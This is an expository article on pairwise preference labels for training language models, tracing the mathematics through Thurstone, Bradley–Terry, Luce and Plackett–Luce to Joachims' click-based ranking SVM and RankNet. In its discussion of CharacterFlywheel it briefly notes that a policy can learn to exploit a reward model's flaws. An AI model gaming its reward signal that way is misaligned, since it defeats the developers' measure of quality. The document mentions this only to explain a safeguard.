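# Pairwise Preference Labels for Language Models and Their Roots in Learning to Rank

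## What a pairwise preference label is and how it resembles a search-ranking example

A pairwise preference label records which of two answers to the same request is better. An annotator, either a person or another AI model, makes that judgment. Chatbot developers train their language models on large collections of these labels. Search engines learn from records with nearly the same structure, each containing a query and two results, one of which suits the query better. Learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that fits scoring functions to these search records, uses much the same mathematics as training on preference labels.

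A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens so far. Repeating this prediction builds an answer one token at a time, as Nathan Lambert describes in *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models. The user's text is the prompt, $x$, and the model's answer is a completion, $y$. Because the software usually picks each token partly at random, one prompt can lead to many different completions. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* therefore treat the model in training as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Here, the policy is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over the possible completions to a prompt.

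To improve a policy, developers need a signal of which completions are good. They can check the result of a sum or run tests on a computer program, but most requests can't be checked this way. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes two commercial chatbots that were given the same request in February 2025, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both wrote passable poems, one in neat rhyming couplets and the other looser, with a play on the three-second memory that goldfish are supposed to have. There is no reference answer to grade them against. A developer could pay a poet to write one and train the policy to imitate it, but Lambert holds that judging is far easier than writing, and that people and models can often pick the better of two answers well before they could produce it themselves.

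An annotator can rate a single completion, say 4 out of 5 for a sentence about Paris, or compare two completions and say which is better. Some comparison forms also allow a tie or ask how large the difference is. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows a five-point version that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point version with no middle, which forces a choice. These comparisons are easy to confuse with ratings because the annotator also enters a single number, but that number describes one completion relative to the other and doesn't grade either. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which completion was preferred.

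### The triplet and its counterpart in search

This leaves a preference triplet, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, made up of the prompt, the winner and the loser. Here is an invented triplet beside an invented search example on the same subject.

| | Preference triplet | Search example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Prompt $x$: "How do I stop cut apples from going brown?" | Query: "stop cut apples going brown" |
| Better | Winner $y_w$: "Toss the slices in a little lemon juice and keep them covered in the fridge." | Passage from a cooking site: "Lemon juice slows browning. Coat the slices, seal the box and chill." |
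| Worse | Loser $y_l$: "Cut apples go brown because the flesh reacts with oxygen in the air." | Passage from a gardening site: "Brown spots on apple leaves in early summer are often a sign of scab." |

The losing completion in this example is true, but it lost because it explains the browning without telling the reader how to prevent it. A preference label only compares the two completions in a pair. Lambert points out that both may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the choice between them.

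Real datasets look much like the table. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the documentation for a training library, specifies three columns, "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected", and illustrates them with "The sky is", "blue" and "green". For search, Microsoft distributes MS MARCO, a collection built from real queries to its Bing search engine. The larger of its two files of text triples has 397,756,691 rows, each with a query, a positive passage and a negative passage.

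A pairwise preference label and a search-ranking triple are more alike in form than in how they are made. In MS MARCO, human annotators mark passages that can be used to answer a query, usually one per training query. The negative passage is one that nobody marked as relevant. *MSMARCO Passage Ranking*, which describes the dataset's files, says that a negative passage could be more relevant than the positive one, but that this should do little harm because the task is to rank the known good passage as high as possible. An annotator who compares two completions has read both, whereas a search triple can be assembled without anyone having compared its two passages.

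### From triplets to scores

A search engine needs a ranking function that scores any passage for its relevance to any query, because it cannot store a judgment for every possible pair. The engine then sorts the passages by score. SBERT's *MS MARCO* page, a guide to training such functions, describes one. The equivalent for language models is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a completion and returns a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$. Developers usually build one from a language model. The common method, according to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, is to add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the completion into a score.

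The parts line up as follows.

| Language models | Search |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Query |
| Completion | Document or passage |
| Winner and loser | Better and worse result |
| Reward | Relevance score |
| Reward model | Ranking function |

Researchers have already drawn this comparison. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) treat the prompt as the query and the completions as the documents, and use loss functions from search. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) does the same and keeps the search term "relevance scores" for the labels on completions. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reward-model training as broadly a ranking problem.

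The policy's place in the table is less settled. Large search systems often use a fast retriever to pull a few hundred or a thousand candidates from the collection, then a slower reranker to put them in order. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats the policy as the retriever and the reward model as the reranker. This fits best-of-N, a common procedure in which the policy writes N completions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Liu and colleagues instead treat the policy as the ranking function and compute each completion's score from the probability the policy gives it. Both readings are workable but slightly inexact, because a retriever finds passages that somebody has already written. In Jin and colleagues' version, the policy's "collection" is the set of all possible strings of tokens up to a fixed length.

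Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, over many triplets, until winners tend to score above losers. The adjustment needs a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the labels badly. The usual one is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

which follows from the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how score differences translate into chances of winning. If the two apple completions start with equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 once the lemon-juice answer is 2 points ahead, and it would be 2.13 if that answer were 2 points behind. At no stage does the calculation need a correct value for either score, and the annotator never supplied one.

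Developers use the triplets in two main ways, both described in *Preferences*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model on the triplets, then train the policy to write completions that earn high rewards. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the policy without a separate reward model, raising the probability of winners relative to losers. The guide describes DPO as simpler and cheaper, and RLHF as more flexible. Both methods can use the same records. In the library that Hugging Face documents, for example, the reward-model trainer and the DPO trainer both take preference data.

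### Three meanings of "pairwise"

Writers on this subject use "pairwise", and its opposite "pointwise", for three different properties of a training method, and often do not say which they mean. A method can be pairwise in one respect and pointwise in another. (A further term, "listwise", covers methods that take a whole list of items at once.)

| Property | Pointwise | Pairwise | Standard reward model |
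|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The annotator rates one completion | The annotator compares two completions | Pairwise |
| Loss | Sets each score against a target value | Sets two scores against each other | Pairwise |
| Model's input | The prompt and one completion | The prompt and two completions together | Pointwise |

The last column often causes confusion. A standard reward model is trained on pairs with a pairwise loss, but it scores each completion separately, without access to the other one. *PaTaRM* (2025), a paper on reward-model design, includes a table that lists pairs as the training data and a single response as the input.

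*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how one team improved a chatbot in production, uses "pointwise" differently from the search-ranking literature. The team trained two models on the same preference data, both starting from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One scores each completion alone, and the paper calls it "pointwise" even though its loss is the pairwise formula given above. The other reads both completions together and outputs which is better. The team randomized the winner's position so that position alone would not reveal the answer. Two surveys, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), also use "pointwise" and "pairwise" to describe how a model scores completions, and *Sailing by the Stars* calls pointwise scoring the most widely used pattern. A reader who comes from search could easily take this to mean,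 wrongly, that most reward models learn from ratings.

Scoring completions one at a time takes fewer readings than comparing every pair. To pick the best of eight, a model needs eight readings if it scores each completion separately and 28 if it compares every pair. Separate scores also put the completions in a consistent order, whereas a model that reads pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *CharacterFlywheel* used the single-completion model to supply rewards in training and both models to evaluate the results, because a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws and a second model of a different design helps guard against this.

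Developers can also use a loss that doesn't match the kind of label they collected, because they can convert one kind of label into the other. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, began as ratings. Lambert describes how its users pair the highest-rated completion to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, which yields triplets even though no annotator compared the two completions. Liu and colleagues instead converted comparisons into a single value per completion. They sampled eight completions per prompt, had a model estimate the chance that each would beat each of the others, and averaged those chances for each completion. They could then try pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses on labels that had all started as comparisons.

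Some of these conversions lose information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rubrics, which are checklists on which a judge marks whether a completion meets each criterion. If one completion meets four of five criteria and another meets three, the checklists show that the first wins, but a label that records only the win doesn't show which criteria either completion met. A detailed label on a single completion can therefore hold more information than a comparison, if the annotator fills it in reliably. The case for comparisons starts from doubt about that reliability.

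*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) looks at methods that build pairs even though a value for each item is available, and finds the reported benefits inconsistent. Pairing improved accuracy in one study of mathematical reasoning and in one of speech quality, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari video games. These results concern the loss, so they don't show whether people give more trustworthy labels when they compare two answers than when they grade them one by one.

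The history of the method answers, at least in part, whether comparisons are better labels than ratings and how to learn scores from comparisons, given that a triplet contains no numbers. Psychologists were working on the second problem by 1927, long before search engines or language models.

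## 1927 to 1975: How scores are recovered from comparisons

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. A judge can say which of two handwriting samples is better but has no unit for the gap between them. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone derived a unit from the judge's inconsistency. A judge who compares the same two samples on different occasions does not always pick the same one. If the judge nearly always picks the same one, the samples are probably far apart, and if the choices split evenly, the samples are close.

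In Thurstone's model, each item has a true value on a scale. Whenever a judge looks at the item, the judge perceives the true value plus a random error, and the item with the higher perceived value at that moment wins. Suppose the errors follow the normal (Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve. The difference between two perceived values is then normal too, and the share of judgments that favor item 1 shows how many standard deviations separate the items. Thurstone's law is

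$$s_1 - s_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\,r\,d_1 d_2}.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the true values, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the standard deviations of the errors, and $r$ is the correlation between the two errors in one judgment. The value $x_{12}$ is item 1's observed share of wins, converted into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 if the choices split evenly and 0.67 if item 1 wins 75% of the time.

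The full law has too many unknowns to be practical, so Thurstone set out five cases with different simplifying assumptions. Even if $r$ is the same for every pair, $n$ items bring $2n-1$ unknowns against $n(n-1)/2$ observed shares, which means that a judge must compare at least five items. Case V, the simplest, takes the errors to be uncorrelated and equally large. With the standard deviation of one error as the unit, the law shrinks to $s_1 - s_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12}$, or equivalently

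$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The $\sqrt 2$ appears because the difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of one. Thurstone thought Case V suitable only for coarse work and wanted experimenters to check that the errors really were equally large.

Case V assumes uncorrelated errors, but Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood may see both samples as better than usual, which correlates the errors. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that a correlation common to all pairs doesn't change what Case V can predict, because anything that shifts both values equally cancels out in the comparison. A rating would include the mood's full effect, but only experiments can show whether people compare more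 reliably than they rate.

Thurstone also pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the method requires no objective standard of correctness. The law uses the share of judgments that agree, whether or not there is a physical quantity to check them against, so it can apply to poems as well as weights.

### Strengths and odds

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo came to a similar model through chess. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. (The title means roughly "The calculation of tournament results as a maximum problem in probability theory".) Each player $i$ has a positive strength $v_i$, and

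$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j}.$$

A player three times as strong as an opponent therefore wins three games in four. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on Zermelo's paper, notes that Zermelo simply asserted this formula. Zermelo applied it to the New York masters' tournament of 1924. The winner, Emanuel Lasker, also a mathematician, wrote to express appreciation, but few others seem to have noticed the paper. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in 1952, probably without knowing of Zermelo's work, and it became known as the Bradley–Terry model.

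Bradley had come to the problem from taste tests. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that tasters give subjective responses and find the task easier when they taste only a few samples at a time and their senses don't tire.

Setting $s_i = \ln v_i$ turns strengths into scores and gives the form that appears in the training loss for reward models:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_i - s_j))}.$$

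Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 trials. The odds, wins to losses, are 3 to 1, and the gap between their scores is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. If B beats C in 60 of 100, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. The gap between A and C is the sum of the unrounded gaps, 1.50. Adding logarithms multiplies the odds, so even without a direct comparison, we can predict that A should beat C with odds of $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$ to 1, or 82% of the time.

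Case V gives almost the same answer. The two shares correspond to normal values of 0.674 and 0.253, which add up to 0.928. That sum converts back to 82.3%, against 81.8% from Bradley–Terry. An experimenter would need more than 20,000 comparisons of A with C to tell this difference from chance. The models' predictions diverge only for lopsided contests. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, C should beat A about once in 362 trials under Bradley–Terry and once in roughly 2,000 under Case V. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually fit real data about equally well.

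Data on A and C can refute the prediction of 82%. With 100 trials per pair, 70 wins for A would not be enough to do so, because the discrepancy is only about 1.7 standard errors after allowing for the uncertainty in all three shares. Sixty wins would be about three standard errors away, which is hard to explain by chance. If the true share were 78%, the logistic curve would be wrong, but a different curve on a single scale could still account for the results. A true share below 75% would rule out every model in which the chance of winning rises with the difference between two scores, because A's lead over C must be at least as large as its lead over B. If C beat A more often than not, the preferences would be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

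An equivalent test treats all three pairs symmetrically by comparing the circle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" with its reverse. Under Bradley–Terry, the two circles are equally likely. In the example, $0.75 \times 0.60 \times 0.18$ and $0.25 \times 0.40 \times 0.82$ are both about 0.08.

### Luce's rule and Gumbel noise

Zermelo had offered no reason for the formula. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce supplied one in 1959, from an assumption about choices among any number of items. Luce's choice axiom holds that narrowing a set of options leaves the relative chances of the remaining ones unchanged. If A is three times as likely as B to be someone's choice from a long menu, it is also three times as likely when only A and B are on offer. The axiom holds exactly when there are strengths such that

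$$P(i \text{ chosen from } S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{k \in S} v_k},$$

and a menu of two gives the Bradley–Terry model.

The axiom easily fails when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter splits trips evenly between a car and a red bus, and a blue bus that differs only in color is added. Luce's rule now gives each option a third of the trips, although one would expect the car to keep its half. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) cite this as a standard criticism in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey of the statistical theory, and note that researchers often accept the axiom anyway because it keeps the mathematics manageable. The axiom is also hard to test fully. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that Luce's original characterization requires data for every possible menu of options, which most experiments and surveys cannot collect.

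Luce's rule looks unrelated to Thurstone's random errors, but it follows from them if the errors have a different distribution. The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many random values, and it is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right. In its standard form, the chance that an error is at most $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. An item with true value $s_i$ then has a perceived value of at most $x$ with probability

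$$F_i(x) = \exp(-v_i e^{-x}), \qquad v_i = e^{s_i}.$$

Item $i$ beats item $j$ when $i$ takes some value $x$ and $j$ falls below it. Summing over all values of $x$ gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} F_j(x)\,F_i'(x)\,dx = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v_i e^{-x} \exp\!\big(-(v_i+v_j)e^{-x}\big)\,dx.$$

The substitution $t = e^{-x}$ reduces this to

$$\int_0^\infty v_i\, e^{-(v_i+v_j)t}\,dt = \frac{v_i}{v_i+v_j} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_i-s_j))}.$$

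Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for when each kind of error might arise. Suppose a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the judge responds to their average, the errors are normal and Thurstone's Case V follows. If the judge responds to the strongest one, the errors are Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, and the Bradley–Terry model follows. Data on pairs can't confirm this explanation. Yellott showed that other error distributions give exactly the same predictions for pairs, and that the Gumbel becomes the only candidate once judges also choose among three items.

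The model doesn't depend on this psychology. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of it, many of which don't involve perceived values. One starts by requiring that each item's total number of wins contain all the information in the data about the scores.

### Fitting the scores

With more than two items and uneven data, the observed odds rarely multiply exactly, so statisticians look for the scores that make all the results together most probable. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$. If the judgments are independent, the probability of the results, known as the likelihood, is a product with one factor per judgment:

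$$L = \prod_{i \ne j} \left(\frac{v_i}{v_i+v_j}\right)^{w_{ij}}, \qquad \ln L = \sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij} \ln \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

The second expression, with its sign reversed, is the sum of the losses used to train reward models, so minimizing that loss maximizes a Bradley–Terry likelihood. Any local maximum of $\ln L$ as a function of the scores is also a global maximum, so a hill-climbing method will reach the maximum if one exists. At the maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

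Zermelo turned that condition into a procedure. With $n_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ and $j$ met, replace each strength by

$$v_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(v_i+v_j)},$$

rescale, and repeat until the numbers settle. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in all.

| Version | Wins | Comparisons | Starting strength | After one round | Final strength |
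|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 251 | 0.250 | 0.137 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 205 | 261 | 0.250 | 0.409 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 56 | 117 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 | 0.250 | 0.204 | 0.143 |

Version 1 has more wins than version 4 but a lower strength, because it was in more than twice as many comparisons. No taster compared versions 3 and 4, yet the fitted strengths give version 3 a 62% chance of beating version 4. Bradley also tested the model against one that gives every pair its own free probability. The test statistic was 2.02, below the value of about 6 needed to reject Bradley–Terry at the usual 5% level.

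Zermelo's procedure can be slow, and faster ones now exist. Another option is gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves all the scores a small step in the direction that raises the likelihood. The Elo system for rating chess players works similarly, taking one such step after each game.

### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged, so the data can determine scores only up to an added constant. Analysts fix the constant by convention, such as by making the scores sum to zero or setting one item's score to zero. In the taste test, Bradley made the strengths sum to 1, which also fixes the constant because adding the same number to every score multiplies every strength by the same factor. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, and a gap of 1 always gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance of winning.

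The items must also form a connected network, so that a chain of comparisons leads from any item to any other. Versions 3 and 4 meet this condition through their shared opponents. If the items fell into two groups with no comparisons between them, an analyst could add 10 to every score in one group without changing the likelihood, and so could not tell from the data which group was better.

Even in a connected network, the estimated scores may not be finite. If one item wins every comparison, raising its score always raises the likelihood, so the score has no finite best estimate. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition for finite scores: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* examines cases where the data fail such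 conditions and some estimated probabilities become 0 or 1, including in models with ties. Statisticians commonly avoid infinite estimates by adding a penalty for extreme scores or, in a Bayesian analysis, a prior distribution that makes them unlikely.

### Rankings and ties

A judge who ranks several items gives more information than one who compares two. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices by Luce's rule. The judge picks the best item from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. For a ranking $i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \dots \succ i_k$,

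$$P(i_1 \succ \dots \succ i_k) = \prod_{m=1}^{k-1} \frac{\exp(s_{i_m})}{\sum_{l=m}^{k} \exp(s_{i_l})}.$$

In the earlier example, A, B and C have strengths in the ratio 4.5 to 1.5 to 1. A comes first with probability $4.5/7$, and B then beats C with probability $1.5/2.5$, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 39%. The probabilities of the three orders that place A above C add up to 82%, the same as the pairwise prediction. Thurstone's mechanism produces the same probabilities for the orders if we add independent Gumbel errors to the scores and sort the results.

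In 1952, Bradley and Terry had already proposed a version for three items. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined a much broader family of distributions over the possible orders of $r$ objects, with up to $r!-1$ parameters, and applied it to data that included election votes. The model now named after Plackett needs only one score per item.

Ties require a further parameter. In a model that Roger Davidson published in 1970, the three outcomes of a comparison have probabilities proportional to

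$$v_i \ \ (i \text{ wins}), \qquad v_j \ \ (j \text{ wins}), \qquad \nu\sqrt{v_i v_j} \ \ (\text{tie}),$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With $\nu = 0.5$, two equal items tie 20% of the time. If one is three times as strong as the other, the outcomes are 62% wins, 21% losses and 18% ties (rounded), and the odds of a win against a loss are still 3 to 1. An alternative from 1967, by Rao and Kupper, adds a threshold, so that a tie occurs when the judge cannot tell two close items apart. Bradley found that the two models give very similar results. Zermelo had suggested a simpler device, which doubles all the wins and losses and counts a draw as one of each. Glickman warns that this makes the estimates look more precise than they are, since it doubles the apparent amount of data.

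### The assumptions and where the theory stands

All these models place every item on a single scale. 100 items form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own win probability, but the Bradley–Terry model describes them all with 99 free numbers. This lets the model predict results for pairs nobody has compared, but it cannot represent circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer tests. Where it failed, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and judges may have responded to it when it appeared.

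A single scale also means one scale for all judges, unless the analyst fits them separately. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgments as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features. Bradley describes a small experiment in which pooling hid such a split. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, judging each pair five times. The first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one taster and 7 of 10 with the other. In the pooled results, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, so it looks as if diet hardly mattered, but a test for disagreement between the tasters gives 8.50, well above the threshold of about 6.

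The likelihood also assumes independent judgments. When a judge remembers an earlier answer and repeats it, the formula overstates how much information the repeat adds. The same problem arises when analysts split a ranking into pairs. A ranking of four items yields six pairs, but they come from one judgment and cannot contradict one another. Fang and colleagues describe this splitting as a common shortcut that treats possibly dependent pairs as independent.

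Much of the recent theory concerns very large sets of items with few comparisons each. According to Fang and colleagues, mathematicians have proved that maximum likelihood recovers all the scores accurately as the number of items grows, even when the number of others each item is compared with is proportional only to the logarithm of the total. This is about as sparse as a random network can be and still be connected. The result assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared. Real comparison networks have clusters and neglected items. There are results for several kinds of uneven network, but no general theory yet. Models that divide the population into groups with different scores are harder still. With two groups, pairwise data generally suffice to identify both sets of scores if there are at least five items and judges compare every pair, but many other cases remain open.

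In search and language-model data, items are compared only within the same query or prompt, which seems to break the basic rule about connected items. Fang and colleagues explain that this does no harm if a single function computes each item's score from its content and its query, because comparisons for one query then help to set the scores for all the others.

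## 1989 to 2010: How search engines learned to rank from pairs of results

A search engine's ranking function scores documents using features of the query and the document, such as how many words they share or whether those words appear in the title. Engineers can set each feature's weight by hand. In 1989 Norbert Fuhr proposed fitting the function to data instead, using regression to find the polynomial in the features that best predicted people's relevance judgments. In 1994 Bartell and colleagues combined the output of several retrieval systems, choosing weights that made the combined ranking correlate with the ranking given by people's judgments. Both methods needed people to judge documents for each query, and the shortage of such judgments held back early systems.

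### Clicks as comparisons

Search engines could also log which results their users clicked. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) argued that a click should not be treated as a judgment that the page is relevant. He used figures from LASER, a search engine for Carnegie Mellon University's computer science pages. Three ranking methods differed substantially in quality when people judged them, but the average rank of the clicked results was almost the same for all three, at 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04. Users apparently clicked on the most promising results they were shown, however good or bad those were.

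Joachims instead read a click as a preference for the clicked result over every unclicked result ranked above it, since the user had passed those over. In the paper's example, a user searched for "support vector machine" and clicked three of the ten results.

| Rank | Result | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kernel Machines | Yes |
| 2 | Support Vector Machine | No |
| 3 | SVM-Light Support Vector Machine | Yes |
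| 4 | An Introduction to Support Vector Machines | No |
| 5 | Support Vector Machine and Kernel Methods References | No |
| 6 | Archives of a mailing list | No |
| 7 | Lucent Technologies: SVM demo applet | Yes |

This session yields five triplets of the form ($q$, winner, loser), where $q$ is the query: $(q, 3, 2)$, $(q, 7, 2)$, $(q, 7, 4)$, $(q, 7, 5)$ and $(q, 7, 6)$. The click on result 1 yields no triplet because no result is above it. The rule also doesn't rank the three clicked results against one another, and it leaves out results 8 to 10, which the user may never have seen.

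All five triplets contradict the order on the screen, because the rule only compares a clicked result with results above it. A ranking function could satisfy all of them by reversing the list. To keep the learned function closer to the original rankings, Joachims added 50 triplets for each clicked result, each ranking that result above a randomly chosen candidate. No user had compared those pairs, but most were likely to be right.

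The rule assumes that users read from the top and consider a result before they skip it. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* by tracking students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students mostly read downward. Before they clicked the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74%. The true figures may be a little higher, because the eye tracker also missed some looks at the clicked result.

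The researchers then asked five judges to rank the results for each query without seeing Google's ranking. When two judges each had a preference between two results, they preferred the same one 89.5% of the time. Preferences inferred from clicks matched a judge's 80.8% of the time. Chance would give 50% in both cases. Measured against the judges' preferences, about one click-derived preference in five was wrong, nearly twice the rate at which two judges disagreed.

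The same study confirmed that single clicks are poor absolute judgments. For some students, the researchers secretly swapped Google's top two results. When the judges preferred the upper result on the screen, these students clicked only that one 15 times and only the lower one once. When the judges preferred the lower result, the students still clicked only the upper one 10 times and only the lower one 7 times. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, since users seem to rely on the engine to put the best result first. The researchers reversed the whole list for other students, who clicked on less relevant results than the rest did.

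Neither change had a significant effect on the accuracy of the skip rule, which was 80% for the swapped lists and 83% for the reversed ones, although with so few students these figures could be off by 7 to 9 points. The rule produces a triplet only when a user passes over a higher result, so trust in the ranking can't create one. Two alternative rules did less well:

- A clicked result beats the unclicked one just below it. This was right 84% of the time on normal lists, but it mostly repeats Google's own order, and a user who blindly clicked the first result every time would have made it 62% accurate. On reversed lists it was right 70% of the time.
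- A later click beats an earlier one. This was right 67% of the time on normal lists and 29% on reversed ones, with very wide margins of error.

Users choose results from a title and a short extract, and the page may be less relevant than these suggest. When judges assessed the pages themselves, preferences inferred with the skip rule matched theirs 78% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 86% of the time. A follow-up, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that preferences inferred from clicks are also reasonably accurate when they compare results from different queries that a user tried while rewording the same search several times.

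These experiments used a small group of students and a few easy questions, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. But an engine can collect far more clicks than judgments for training, and Joachims and colleagues suggest that the quantity might more than make up for the extra errors.

### The ranking SVM

To learn from the triplets, Joachims adapted the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for dividing examples into two classes. The score of document $a$ for query $q$ is a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \phi(q, a)$, where $\phi(q,a)$ is the list of feature values and $w$ is the list of weights. For each triplet, let $d$ be the winner's score minus the loser's, so the pair is in the right order if $d$ is positive.

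Ideally, one would choose the weights that leave the fewest pairs in the wrong order. This is equivalent to maximizing Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Five documents form ten pairs, so a ranking with three pairs reversed has a tau of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. But finding the best weights by this standard is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. Joachims replaced the count of errors with a penalty that is easier to minimize:

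$$\tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{\text{triplets}} \max(0,\, 1 - d).$$

The term $\max(0, 1-d)$ is the hinge loss. It is zero when the winner leads by at least 1, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. If no lead were required, setting every weight to zero would give all documents the same score and make the whole expression zero. The first term keeps the weights small, because otherwise the learner could reach a lead of 1 by multiplying them all by a large number. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. The whole expression is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

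Since $d = w \cdot \big(\phi(q, \text{winner}) - \phi(q, \text{loser})\big)$, training requires only the difference between the two feature lists. An ordinary SVM can treat each difference as one example to classify.

Joachims tried the method on a metasearch engine, which merged results from Google and four other engines. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it, and Joachims trained the ranking SVM on the clicks from 260 of their queries. The test mixed the learned ranking with Google's in one list, so that however far down users read, they saw almost the same number of top results from each. Users clicked more of the learned ranking's results on 29 of 88 queries and more of Google's on 13. On the other 46, they clicked equally many from each or none. The difference is statistically significant. However, the learned function used Google's ranking as an input,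 and a place in Google's top ten had the second-largest weight (0.48), after the match between the query and the title (0.60). Joachims had therefore used the clicks to adjust and combine existing rankings for one small group of users, not to build a better search engine than Google from 260 queries.

### RankNet and the logistic loss

At Microsoft, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, used a neural network to compute the scores and a different loss to train it. Their system, RankNet, turns the score difference into a probability that the first document should rank higher, $1/(1+e^{-d})$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the label says that it definitely should, the loss is

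$$\log(1 + e^{-d}),$$

which is another way of writing the loss for reward models, $-\log \sigma(d)$. The team trained the network by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient with respect to the winner's score is $-1/(1+e^{d})$, and for the loser's score it is the same with a plus sign, so each step raises the winner and lowers the loser by the same pressure.

| Winner's lead $d$ | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Logistic gradient for the winner |
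|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 2.13 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

When a pair is in the wrong order, both losses grow roughly linearly as the mistake gets worse. This limits how strongly a wrong label can affect the scores, whereas with a squared error the effect would keep growing. Once the order is right, the hinge loss stops falling when the lead reaches 1, but the logistic loss keeps falling slightly as the lead grows.

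The logistic loss can also use uncertain labels. If the target probability is $P$ instead of 1, the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{-d}) + (1-P)\,d$. For a tie, $P = 0.5$ and the minimum is at $d = 0$, so training pulls the two scores together. Burges and colleagues tried this on artificial data, and adding the ties made almost no difference. The network ordered 69.0% of the test pairs correctly without them and 68.8% with them.

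Human judges graded individual documents from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match), and the researchers built RankNet's training pairs from documents that had different grades for the same query. The labels were therefore pointwise, although the loss was pairwise. The network also read one document at a time, because Burges and colleagues considered a model that reads two at a time too slow for many applications.

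### Why only differences within a query matter

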